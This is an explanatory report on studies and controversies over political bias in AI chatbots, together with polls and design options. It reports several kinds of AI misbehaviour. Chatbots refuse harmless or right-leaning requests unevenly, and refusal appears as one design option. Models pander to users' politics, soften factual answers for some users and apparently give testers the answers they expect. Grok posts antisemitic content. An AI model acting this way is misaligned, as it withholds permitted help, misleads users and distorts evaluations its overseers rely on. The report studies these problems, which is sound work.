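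Lifting the word limit gave the models room for a second argument. Removing the rest of the system prompt had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5, even though none of those instructions mentioned politics. One of them told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication attributes the effect to the word "essay", which it says led the model to argue for one side, as students often do in essays. When the instruction avoided the word, the answers seemed to become less one-sided, but the difference was within the margin of error.

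The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquest, among others. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers.

This step changed the questions but not the model's behaviour. The percentages imply five answers to each of 30 questions, of which the replication dropped 11 and kept 19. GPT-5.5 would then have given 51 one-sided left-leaning answers to the full set, 36 of them to the dropped questions. All 14 of Claude's one-sided answers were to the dropped questions.

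Dropping the questions is reasonable if the aim is to measure balance on current disputes between the parties. A chatbot that gives only one side on whether America should become authoritarian isn't showing a Democratic bias. But anyone who holds an unpopular view will still see a one-sided answer, and they may take it as evidence that the chatbot is against them.

### The lean that remained

An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. In the replication, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, therefore scored the answers to the 19 remaining questions more strictly. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial attention. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed some preference for the left, but all of those gave right-leaning arguments substantial attention.

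The graders also judged each answer's overall position, including its evidence, framing and conclusion. They placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left and the rest were moderate. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left.

The replication therefore refutes the claim that GPT-5.5 usually hides the right's arguments, but it supports the claim that GPT-5.5 leans left. This agrees with the studies in which people rated OpenAI's answers without knowing their source. Users who see a mild left-wing lean in ChatGPT may be right, but those who think it never presents the conservative case are probably wrong.

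Readers of the replication raised several objections, including that a model could always mention both sides and still pick the left-wing policy whenever asked to choose, which few people would call neutral. This objection applies to the 15.8% figure but less to the stricter scores, which took preferences and conclusions into account.

Another reader thought that asking political questions was the wrong way to test for bias. In this reader's experience, models are less likely to follow evidence when it contradicts a feminist position. A better test would give a model evidence and arguments from each side and check whether it follows both equally far. The reader offered no measurements, but such a bias would be hard for users to notice because it could affect answers that don't look political.

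Readers also asked what a perfectly central score would mean, since a model could get one by combining very different views or by consistently defending centrism.

### Testing the model and testing the app

Many researchers test models through an API, a connection that lets software send questions directly to a model. Chatbot apps add tools, memory and hidden instructions called a system prompt. Removing the system prompt made the test more realistic in one way, but less realistic in another because people who open ChatGPT get OpenAI's own system prompt.

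*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to identical questions sent through the API and through the chatbot apps, using seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts and adjusting the API's settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap.

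The nine tests covered general ability, social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability, but not political slant, so we don't know how much political scores would differ between the API and the app, or in which direction.

### The person a model thinks is asking

Tests of political slant usually leave out who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether that matters. In April 2026 they gave six models multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Then they repeated the 500 questions that divided the parties most, adding one sentence in which the user claimed a political identity.

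| What the user said first | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| That they were a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| That they were a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence moved the six models by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive sentence moved them by 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure of how far the models' answers moved towards each party's, the conservative shift was about eight times as large as the progressive one.

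Part of that difference comes from the starting point. If a model agrees with Democrats on 75% of questions, its agreement can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by up to 75. The models that started furthest left also shifted the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign that the models were adapting to the user. But the correlation is based on only six models, and those that started furthest left had the most room to move right.

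The original left-wing lean may have been a form of flattery. When the researchers asked the models to describe who was likely asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. A political test might therefore partly measure a model's tendency to give the answers it predicts testers want.

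A further check suggests that this does not explain the whole lean. The researchers introduced the user as either an ordinary American, a student doing homework, or a retiree filling in a survey. The student got almost the same answers as a user with no introduction. Answers to the other two moved slightly to the right, by less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative Republican. People who don't mention their politics would probably still get left-leaning answers to such questions.

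The models answered survey questions with single letters, and the added sentence asked for the model's view "as a conservative Republican". A model could interpret that as a request for a conservative answer. The experiment shows how far the models' answers can shift, but few users start a conversation by stating their party.

### Simulated users in longer conversations

People more often reveal their politics through the views they express than by naming their ideology. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI model play five kinds of user, from extreme conservative to extreme liberal, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and with Grok. The simulated users argued for their views but never stated their ideology.

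*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That range warrants caution because the user was simulated by a model that was instructed to persuade the chatbot and also judged when it had succeeded. A model playing an activist might wrongly count a polite reply as agreement.

The factual questions at the end of each conversation give clearer evidence. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT said "no" outright to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users but to only 60% to 70% of extreme conservatives. The others tended to get a softer reply, which acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Grok said "no" outright to about 75% of liberals and 65% of extreme conservatives.

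Neither chatbot softened its answer much on whether vaccines do more harm than good, and ChatGPT named human activity as the main cause of global warming whoever was asking. But the adaptation did extend to some subjects unrelated to policy. ChatGPT made 39% of its health-food restaurant recommendations to extreme liberals, who were a fifth of the simulated users.

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in 7,674 real conversations with older ChatGPT models. They scored wording from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Repeating a user's vocabulary could make an answer feel less biased to that user, though it isn't the same as agreeing with them.

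Timoneda found more varied results in 7,500 scripted conversations with six newer systems. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in most conversations and moved towards the user's views, whether the user was conservative or liberal. The same model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of the answers the Post collected. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma refused to take a position for anyone.

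Claude Opus 4.8 stated its own position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else. When it did answer these users, it didn't adopt their views. A test of Claude's average position would miss this difference, and a user who gets a refusal can't know that someone with other politics got an answer.

While the scripted users were still explaining their views on abortion, most systems went along with liberals more readily than with conservatives. Claude and Grok were the exceptions. Törnberg and Schimmel's results might instead suggest that systems adapt more to conservatives. The direction of the asymmetry seems to depend on the topic, the model and how the user reveals their politics.

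### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT through 160 people's own accounts instead of inventing users. A browser extension submitted questions about subjects ranging from tariffs and voting advice to local events such as a Trump rally.

The extension sent each question to ChatGPT twice in each memory setting, because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers compared the difference in slant between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers in the same setting. Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, and the increase was largest for questions about news. The average shift towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations.

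That is very small, less than 2% of the graders' scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory on would favour the user's party more than a randomly chosen answer with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A user could hardly detect the effect of memory from one answer. Asking again would not help much, because the user couldn't tell whether memory or random variation had caused any difference. The shift also seems to be mostly in emphasis. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice gave an outright recommendation. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes recommendations more likely.

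Personalisation that shifts an answer towards the user's party can make it look more balanced if the default answer leans the other way. One Republican in Ohio cared most about prescription drug costs and asked how to vote in the Senate race. The graders rated the answer −1.5 with memory off, which favours the Democrat, and 0, or neutral, with memory on.

An earlier study of ChatGPT's memory, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), found that when ChatGPT had no information about a user, its answers most resembled those it gave left-leaning users. If that is still true, memory could do more to balance answers for conservatives than for liberals. The Princeton researchers' preliminary results don't show whether this happened generally.

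The real accounts produced a far smaller shift than the experiments with stated identities. Stored conversations may reveal little about a user's politics, and a long answer about a Senate race has more room for both sides than a single-letter answer. ChatGPT can also often see a user's name and rough location with memory off, so the 0.10 figure measures the effect of memory and may leave out other kinds of personalisation.

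This shift moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so its effects on the total vote might largely cancel out, though even a tiny shift could matter if it moved millions of people in the same direction. The more likely harm is that people on each side would get slightly different accounts of the same election without knowing it.

### The same models in Swedish politics

Most of these tests judged balance by the distance between Democrats and Republicans. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used Sweden's eight parliamentary parties instead. Before the election of September 2026, they gave six models writing tasks in Swedish, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts:

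107 proposals × 77 tasks × 3 wordings × 6 models = 148,302 texts

The wordings asked for a text about the proposal, a text saying it was a good idea or a text saying it was a bad idea. The models usually argued the side that the user requested. To find their default positions, the researchers used only the texts without a requested verdict. A model grader scored each one from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). The researchers then compared the average scores with the parties' positions on 97 of the proposals:

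distance from a party = average of |model's position − party's position|

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party that has moved right on crime and defence, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. Claude, for example, was 1.48 points from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the centre-right Moderates. Grok was almost equally close to those two parties. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

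Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender, as these scores show:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport people immediately for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

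The table also gives reason to doubt that the other models are centrist. On average they supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act and deporting people for minor offences. They seem to have gone along with many proposals from both the left and the right, and no model argued against any proposal in most of its texts. That is understandable, because even the supposedly neutral wording could ask for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that agrees with both sides' proposals will look moderate on average, even though its individual texts are one-sided.

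Grok's agreeableness may also explain part of its high scores on conservative proposals, since it wrote entirely supportive texts more often than any other model. Its opposition to a third legal gender is better evidence of a conservative lean, because agreeableness can't explain it.

The distance measure has a similar problem. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every proposal would therefore appear closest to the party with the mildest answers, even though its texts favored no party. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

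Even with these flaws, the Swedish results show how much a finding of bias depends on the parties chosen for comparison. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. With only two parties, a model whose answers support public healthcare counts as leaning towards the Democrats. In countries where conservatives also accept public healthcare, the same answers wouldn't reveal a party preference. A single left-right scale can also hide combinations of views, such as the Social Democrats' support for welfare and their tougher line on crime.

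American complaints may still be justified. Republicans in Ohio will judge ChatGPT by the choices they face there, and an answer can favour their opponents even if it would seem moderate in Stockholm. A company with users in both places can't satisfy everyone with one fixed political centre. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, says on a University of Michigan School of Information page that companies' design decisions can also introduce biases beyond party politics, which no comparison with parties would reveal.

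Studies in countries with more than two major parties don't always find chatbots balanced. In Denmark, researchers asked leading models to take positions on statements from quizzes that match voters with candidates. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The Swedish team asked models to write texts instead, and this difference in task may explain the different conclusions better than any difference between Danish and Swedish politics.

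## Opinion surveys and public controversies

People can have firm opinions about a chatbot's politics without reading its answers. Few American adults use Grok or Claude, and among those aged 65 and over, only 3% use Grok and 1% use Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Most people who have a view of these two chatbots must have formed it from news reports, politicians or their opinions of the companies that make them.

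### Trust in AI by party

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens, from March 31 to April 2, how much they trusted AI to do various things. Only 8% trusted it a great deal to make unbiased decisions, and another 24% trusted it a fair amount. By comparison, 47% trusted it at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. Many people seem readier to trust AI to be accurate than to be unbiased, which resembles Hovland's distinction between expertise and trustworthiness.

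Party made little difference. Among Republicans, 37% had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, compared with 35% of Democrats and 28% of independents. Age mattered more, since 39% of people under 30 had that much trust, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. Republicans should have been much more suspicious than Democrats if people were thinking of the left-wing slant that researchers have found in many chatbots' answers. But "unbiased decisions" can also suggest hiring or bank loans, so Republicans and Democrats may have been thinking of different kinds of bias when they gave similar answers.

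Polls that mention politics show similar results. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Republicans were slightly more trusting than Democrats (39% against 34%). The article describes these people as trusting AI "a great deal", but the figures probably include people with only moderate trust, because at most 43% of all voters gave an answer other than little or no trust.

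Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterms. The figure was 63% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans, a difference too small to mean much in a survey of 1,000 people. In a February YouGov poll (2026) on trust in AI generally, 35% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust, with Republicans expressing more trust than Democrats.

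Distrust of AI predates the current disputes. In a 2024 AP-NORC poll, about two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that AI tools gave them reliable, factual information. In *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results*, Swenson and Sanders (2024) interviewed Jim Duggan, a conservative in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. A poll about AI in general can't separate willingness to use it for work from trust in it on politics. The 2024 question differs from those asked in 2026, so the results don't show whether trust has risen or fallen.

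The Pew Research Center did repeat two of its questions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party, including people who lean towards it, with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
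| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

Among all adults, the figure for companies was 59% in both years, although the parties had moved in opposite directions. Changes in chatbots' answers are unlikely to explain why Republicans warmed to AI companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests in late 2025 in which the mainstream chatbots that would answer, except Grok, leaned left much as they had in 2024.

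The change of president in January 2025 is a more obvious explanation. The partisan gap in confidence in government regulation reversed, as one would expect when a new party takes the White House, and many AI executives had been courting the new administration. Brookings mentions Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" on Meta's platforms and the plaque with a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave Donald Trump.

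### OpenAI's reputation and its answers

The 2026 Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible companies, found the same shift for particular firms. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reports that the gap was 12 points by 2026, but doesn't say how much of the change came from Republicans raising their opinion and how much from Democrats lowering theirs.

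Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, even though ratings of its answers by people who didn't know who wrote them pointed to a left-wing lean, both in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study and in Stray and colleagues'. These results don't contradict each other, because a reputation score covers much more than political slant. But they show that a developer can't infer how people see its chatbot's politics from how they see the company, or the reverse.

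The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, which is known for making chips, not a chatbot, so slanted chatbot answers can't have caused that change. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Anthropic ranked 15th overall, with a gap of 1 point, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

Anthropic's work on even-handedness probably doesn't explain its small gap, because only 6% of adults use Claude and few of the people rating the company can have noticed that work. Many more may have heard that Anthropic infuriated the administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute could have raised Anthropic's standing among Democrats and kept the gap small.

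### Asking whether ChatGPT is liberal

Pollsters usually ask about trust, accuracy or regulation, and seldom ask whether a named chatbot is liberal or conservative. *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for April 11, 2023* (Rasmussen, 2023) summarises an exception, a survey of 1,000 registered voters from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The voters were asked whether ChatGPT's answers generally have a conservative bias, have a liberal bias or are neutral.

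The survey gives results for all voters and for the 24% who had used ChatGPT. From these one can estimate what everyone else thought:

share among the rest = (share of all voters − 0.24 × share of users) ÷ 0.76

| View of ChatGPT's answers | All voters | Had used it | The rest (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal bias | 16% | 23% | 14% |
| Conservative bias | 7% | 18% | 4% |
| Neutral | 28% | 46% | 22% |
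| Not sure | 49% | 13% | 60% |

ChatGPT's reputation for being liberal was stronger among people who hadn't used it than among users. Most non-users said they weren't sure whether it was biased, but about 40% gave an opinion, and those who saw a bias called it liberal roughly four times as often as conservative. Among users who saw a bias, nearly equal numbers called it liberal and conservative.

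The published percentages are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from about three to one to more than five to one. Only about 240 people had used ChatGPT, and early users probably differed from other voters in age, education and politics. The non-users may also have been closer to the truth, since researchers later found a left-wing lean in answers from OpenAI's models, but they couldn't have learned this from their own conversations with ChatGPT.

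This poll is too old to describe opinion in 2026. Since then, ChatGPT has gone through many versions, Grok has appeared, and the companies' politics have become news. People may have formed newer impressions from three public controversies and a boycott.

### Gemini's images, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini that created pictures of people. The company had tuned it to show a wide range of people, so that a user who asked for a picture of a doctor or a footballer would not always get someone of the same race. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Nazis, American Founding Fathers and 19th-century US senators with historically impossible ethnicities.

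*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". Conservatives took Gemini's pictures as evidence of the company's politics. An exchange in which Gemini declined to say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm circulated in the same month and strengthened that impression.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for the time being and apologised. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) admitted that the feature had "missed the mark". He blamed Google's tuning, which "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model's having become far more cautious than the company intended, so that it refused harmless requests (quoted in Engadget, *Google explains why Gemini's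 image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*).

If that account is right, Google chose to make Gemini vary the people it drew but did not intend it to draw Black Nazis. That choice reflected a view about fairness that conservatives were more likely to question. The critics were wrong that Google was deliberately rewriting history, but they had correctly noticed a value judgement behind the pictures.

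The episode doesn't seem to have ruined Gemini. By February 2026 only ChatGPT had more American users, and Google's models had seemed the least slanted in the blind ratings of 2025. These figures don't show how many more people would have used or trusted Gemini if the pictures had never appeared. Google also offers Gemini through products people already have, which could keep usage high despite considerable distrust.

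### Grok's instructions, 2025

The Gemini pictures were an unwanted result of a rule about diversity, whereas xAI's political aim was explicit. The Decoder reports that Musk, xAI's owner, had presented Grok as a counterweight to models like ChatGPT and wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts".

Some of Musk's interventions were public. In July 2025 a user of X, his social network, asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that the next day a new version answered the same question with low fertility rates.

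Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. On July 8, as condemnation spread, xAI said it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025).

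The company later apologised and blamed a different change. It said an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. One instruction was to be blunt and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also led Grok to draw on users' posts on X, including extremist ones.

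Such an accident is plausible, and it would explain why the worst posts came in a short burst. It doesn't clear xAI of responsibility, because the old line was an instruction much like the one the company had deliberately added a few days earlier. The Decoder gives another reason for scepticism. When the newly released Grok 4 was asked about subjects such as immigration and abortion, the reasoning it wrote out before answering showed it searching for Musk's posts. xAI said it would correct this.

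xAI stopped Grok's replies on X for a time, removed the code and published the new system prompt, so outsiders can now read part of what Grok has been told. They still know little about how xAI trains it. Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the same week, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that her announcement didn't mention Grok and that she had reportedly been planning to leave for months.

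The changes to Grok moved some of its answers to the right and others to the left. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions (summarised in FlowingData, 2025). By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. In later tests by Brookings researchers, Grok had shifted clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but a Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

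In July 2025, the news covered Grok's most extreme posts on a social network, and someone who knew it only from that coverage would reasonably have placed it on the far right. A few weeks later, people who read its ordinary answers to questions about policies such as tariffs and gun control, without knowing their source, thought it leaned further left than any other major model. A chatbot's reputation is likely to depend more on its worst moments than on its typical behaviour, because typical answers are not newsworthy.

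No survey measured how the episode affected trust in Grok. Pew's figures can't be used to measure an effect on use either. Gottfried and colleagues note that the question covered only ChatGPT before 2026, so there is no earlier result to compare with Grok's 8%.

### Chatbots sold as conservative

Dissatisfaction with mainstream chatbots has also created a market for openly conservative ones. Brookings researchers tested mainstream models along with two conservative ones, Arya from the social media platform Gab and Truth Search from Trump's Truth Social.

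Arya was the most conservative model on both dimensions of the Political Compass. When the researchers asked it to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But when they asked it each of about 80 questions three times, its answers differed on 42.5% of them. In the Washington Post's test, which asked for arguments instead of a choice between options, it also often gave only the left's side.

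Truth Search is a clearer example of a chatbot that looks more conservative than its answers are. It cited a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, often articles that had little to do with the question. When it was asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, its sources included one article about Trump at the United Nations and another about the Chinese Communist Party. Yet its answers put it left of centre on the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left". A conservative who judged it by its owner and its links would trust it, and a liberal might avoid it, for reasons that have little to do with what it writes.

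### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order applies to government purchases, not to the chatbots companies offer the public. But companies build both on the same models, so the order could also affect how public chatbots answer.

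In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies to carry out the order mainly through contracts. Agencies must make the two principles a condition of purchase and ask vendors for documents that describe the model and its acceptable uses. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

The case for the order is that the government is asking for what any careful buyer would want. Critics quoted by Fox News say that chatbots rely on left-leaning news sources and silence opposing views. One of them, David Bozell, is president of the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group that has run its own studies of chatbots. The group has a political aim, but there is other evidence of a slant. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's research, Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-wing slant in most models. Officials also serve citizens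 of every party. If an agency uses a model to summarise public comments on a new rule, a slant in the summary could affect people who never chose that model and don't know the agency used it.

Opponents object first to how the order defines bias. According to Brookings, the order counts "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the ideas that make a model ideological. Americans disagree about whether systemic racism exists and how much it explains, so a government that lists the idea as a form of bias has taken a side. The examples Brookings gives include no conservative ideas. *AI’s Political Architecture* accepts that the order responds to a real anxiety, but argues that the order offers no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

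The other objection is that a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to please whoever is in office, and a later administration could use the same power to make different demands. Brookings warns that making chatbots more conservative to win favour with officials would undermine trust just as a liberal slant does. A user who knows about this pressure can't easily tell whether an answer is balanced because the evidence is mixed or because the company fears losing a contract.

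So far the order's effect on answers seems slight. Brookings found no meaningful move to the right in mainstream models in late 2025, except in Grok. The Decoder reached a similar conclusion from the Post's test in June 2026, though the new purchasing rules had been in place for only about three months. Companies may also have responded in ways these tests couldn't detect. The administration's open conflict with Anthropic in 2026 was over surveillance and weapons, so it offers little evidence of how agencies have applied the order.

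The order has had a clearer effect on how people interpret companies' efforts to be neutral. Anthropic published its even-handedness test in November 2025, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused it of pushing liberal ideology. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) described the test in the context of the government's campaign. Fortune later corrected the article, which had misstated when and why Anthropic began training Claude to be even-handed. The training began in early 2024, well before the order. If a reporter covering the company could misread its motives, ordinary users could too. A liberal might think Anthropic had given in to the government, while a conservative might think it had done so too late.

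In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with doubts about government regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. The rise may be connected with the order, but Pew's question didn't mention it, and most Democrats would probably have lost confidence in any regulation under Trump.

### QuitGPT

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to OpenAI's politics, not to a rightward lean in ChatGPT's answers. Their objections included a large donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, to a committee that supports Trump.

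The QuitGPT campaign resembles the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which Democrats read about Sam Altman's gift to Trump's inaugural fund and then found ChatGPT less persuasive. However, QuitGPT's supporters had chosen to pay attention to such facts, while the experiment's participants were shown them.

Brand tracking by YouGov (2026) gives some idea of how ChatGPT's popularity changed. YouGov asks people which AI tools they would consider using and which of these they prefer.

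| Chatbot | Change in preference, February to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −5.9 points |
| Gemini | +6.8 points |
| Copilot | +3.0 points |
| Claude | +0.8 points |

ChatGPT's fall is consistent with a successful boycott, but the other rows of the table are less so. People who left ChatGPT to protest its maker's ties to Trump had an obvious alternative in Claude, whose maker had just defied the administration. Yet Claude gained less than a point, while the largest gains went to Google and Microsoft, neither of which was known for opposing Trump. Convenience or better products could explain that pattern more easily than politics. Some protesters may also have left before February, in which case the table would not show their departure.

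ChatGPT was still far ahead of its rivals in July. Pew's figure for its use rose from 34% of adults in 2025 to 44% in February 2026, although the question's wording changed, so the comparison is inexact. Over roughly the same period, a 12-point partisan gap opened in OpenAI's reputation. People evidently keep using chatbots from companies they dislike, much as Jim Duggan kept using one whose answers on politics he wouldn't trust.

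### Why the cause of a change in opinion is hard to find

Several things could have made Democrats more suspicious of AI companies, and polls can't separate their effects. Between Pew's surveys of 2024 and 2026, the presidency changed hands, Grok praised Hitler, Trump signed the order on AI, and technology executives made a show of friendship with him. Worries unrelated to political slant could also have increased Democrats' suspicion. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Axios also mentions data centres and energy costs.

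The mix of respondents may also have changed. Chatbot use grew quickly over these two years, so a poll of users in 2026 includes many people who had not yet tried one in 2024. If these newer users trust AI less than earlier users did, average trust among users will fall even if nobody has changed their mind.

People's existing views also affect which controversies they hear about. Someone who already dislikes Musk is more likely to read about Grok's antisemitic posts, remember them and tell a pollster that Grok can't be trusted. Knowledge of the posts would then correlate with distrust of Grok even if the posts hadn't caused it.

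The timing of most surveys makes the effect of a controversy even harder to measure. None of the polls described here questioned people about Gemini just before and just after February 2024, or about Grok just before and just after July 8, 2025. A pollster would need to start before the next controversy to measure its effect, asking the same people every month which way they think each named chatbot leans, how much they trust it and whether they use it. If trust in one chatbot then fell sharply while trust in its competitors held steady, the controversy would be a likely cause. But if the controversy damaged trust in every chatbot, this comparison would understate its effect.

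## Design options for earning trust across political divides

A developer can choose how its chatbot handles politics, what the company says publicly about that, and who gets to check it, but not who wins an election or how newspapers cover the chatbot. The table compares five options. A developer can combine several of them, for example by publishing the rules behind a balanced default.

| Option | Likely effect on perceived slant | Likely effect on warranted trust | Main cost |
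|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced default answers | Falls on both sides, though some committed users still see bias | Rises if the added arguments are sound | False balance where the evidence favours one side |
| Declining political questions | Low if the chatbot refuses everyone | Changes little, since users get nothing to rely on | Users stay uninformed |
| Adapting to the user's politics | Falls for almost everyone | Falls, because people trust a worse guide | Opposing users get different accounts |
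| Declaring a lean | Rises among opponents | Rises if the declaration is accurate | Opponents leave |
| Publishing the rules and allowing outside tests | Changes little, since few users read them | Rises if the company fixes the faults that testers find | Critics get new material |

### Who defends each option

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend making balanced answers the default. Anthropic writes in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that answers should help people "reach their own conclusions". OpenAI promises in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". The best evidence for this option comes from a study by Stray and colleagues, in which readers approved of balanced answers only about 8% less than of arguments for their own side.

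Andrew Hall generally favours neutrality on contested questions but sees two problems with it. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there is "no clean solution" to the risk that neutral answers reinforce the status quo, and he advises companies to decide which values they consider non-negotiable. He also writes in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that some models are so committed to covering all sides that users may not learn what is going on. Hall is an adviser to Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots.

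Some researchers want chatbots to stay out of politics, or at least want voters not to ask them for advice, as the University of Copenhagen team recommends. Google partly follows this approach. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Google's default search results still left out AI-generated text on election queries in June 2026, although Gemini answered them. Bernard also questions why OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals as a sign of bias.

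Refusing political requests can favour one side if a chatbot does it unevenly. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found that chatbots were more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre content than for left-of-centre content, as Lucas (2026) reports in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*. Its 2025 follow-up found fewer refusals overall. Refusals can also confuse people. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that some models refused without explanation while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons.

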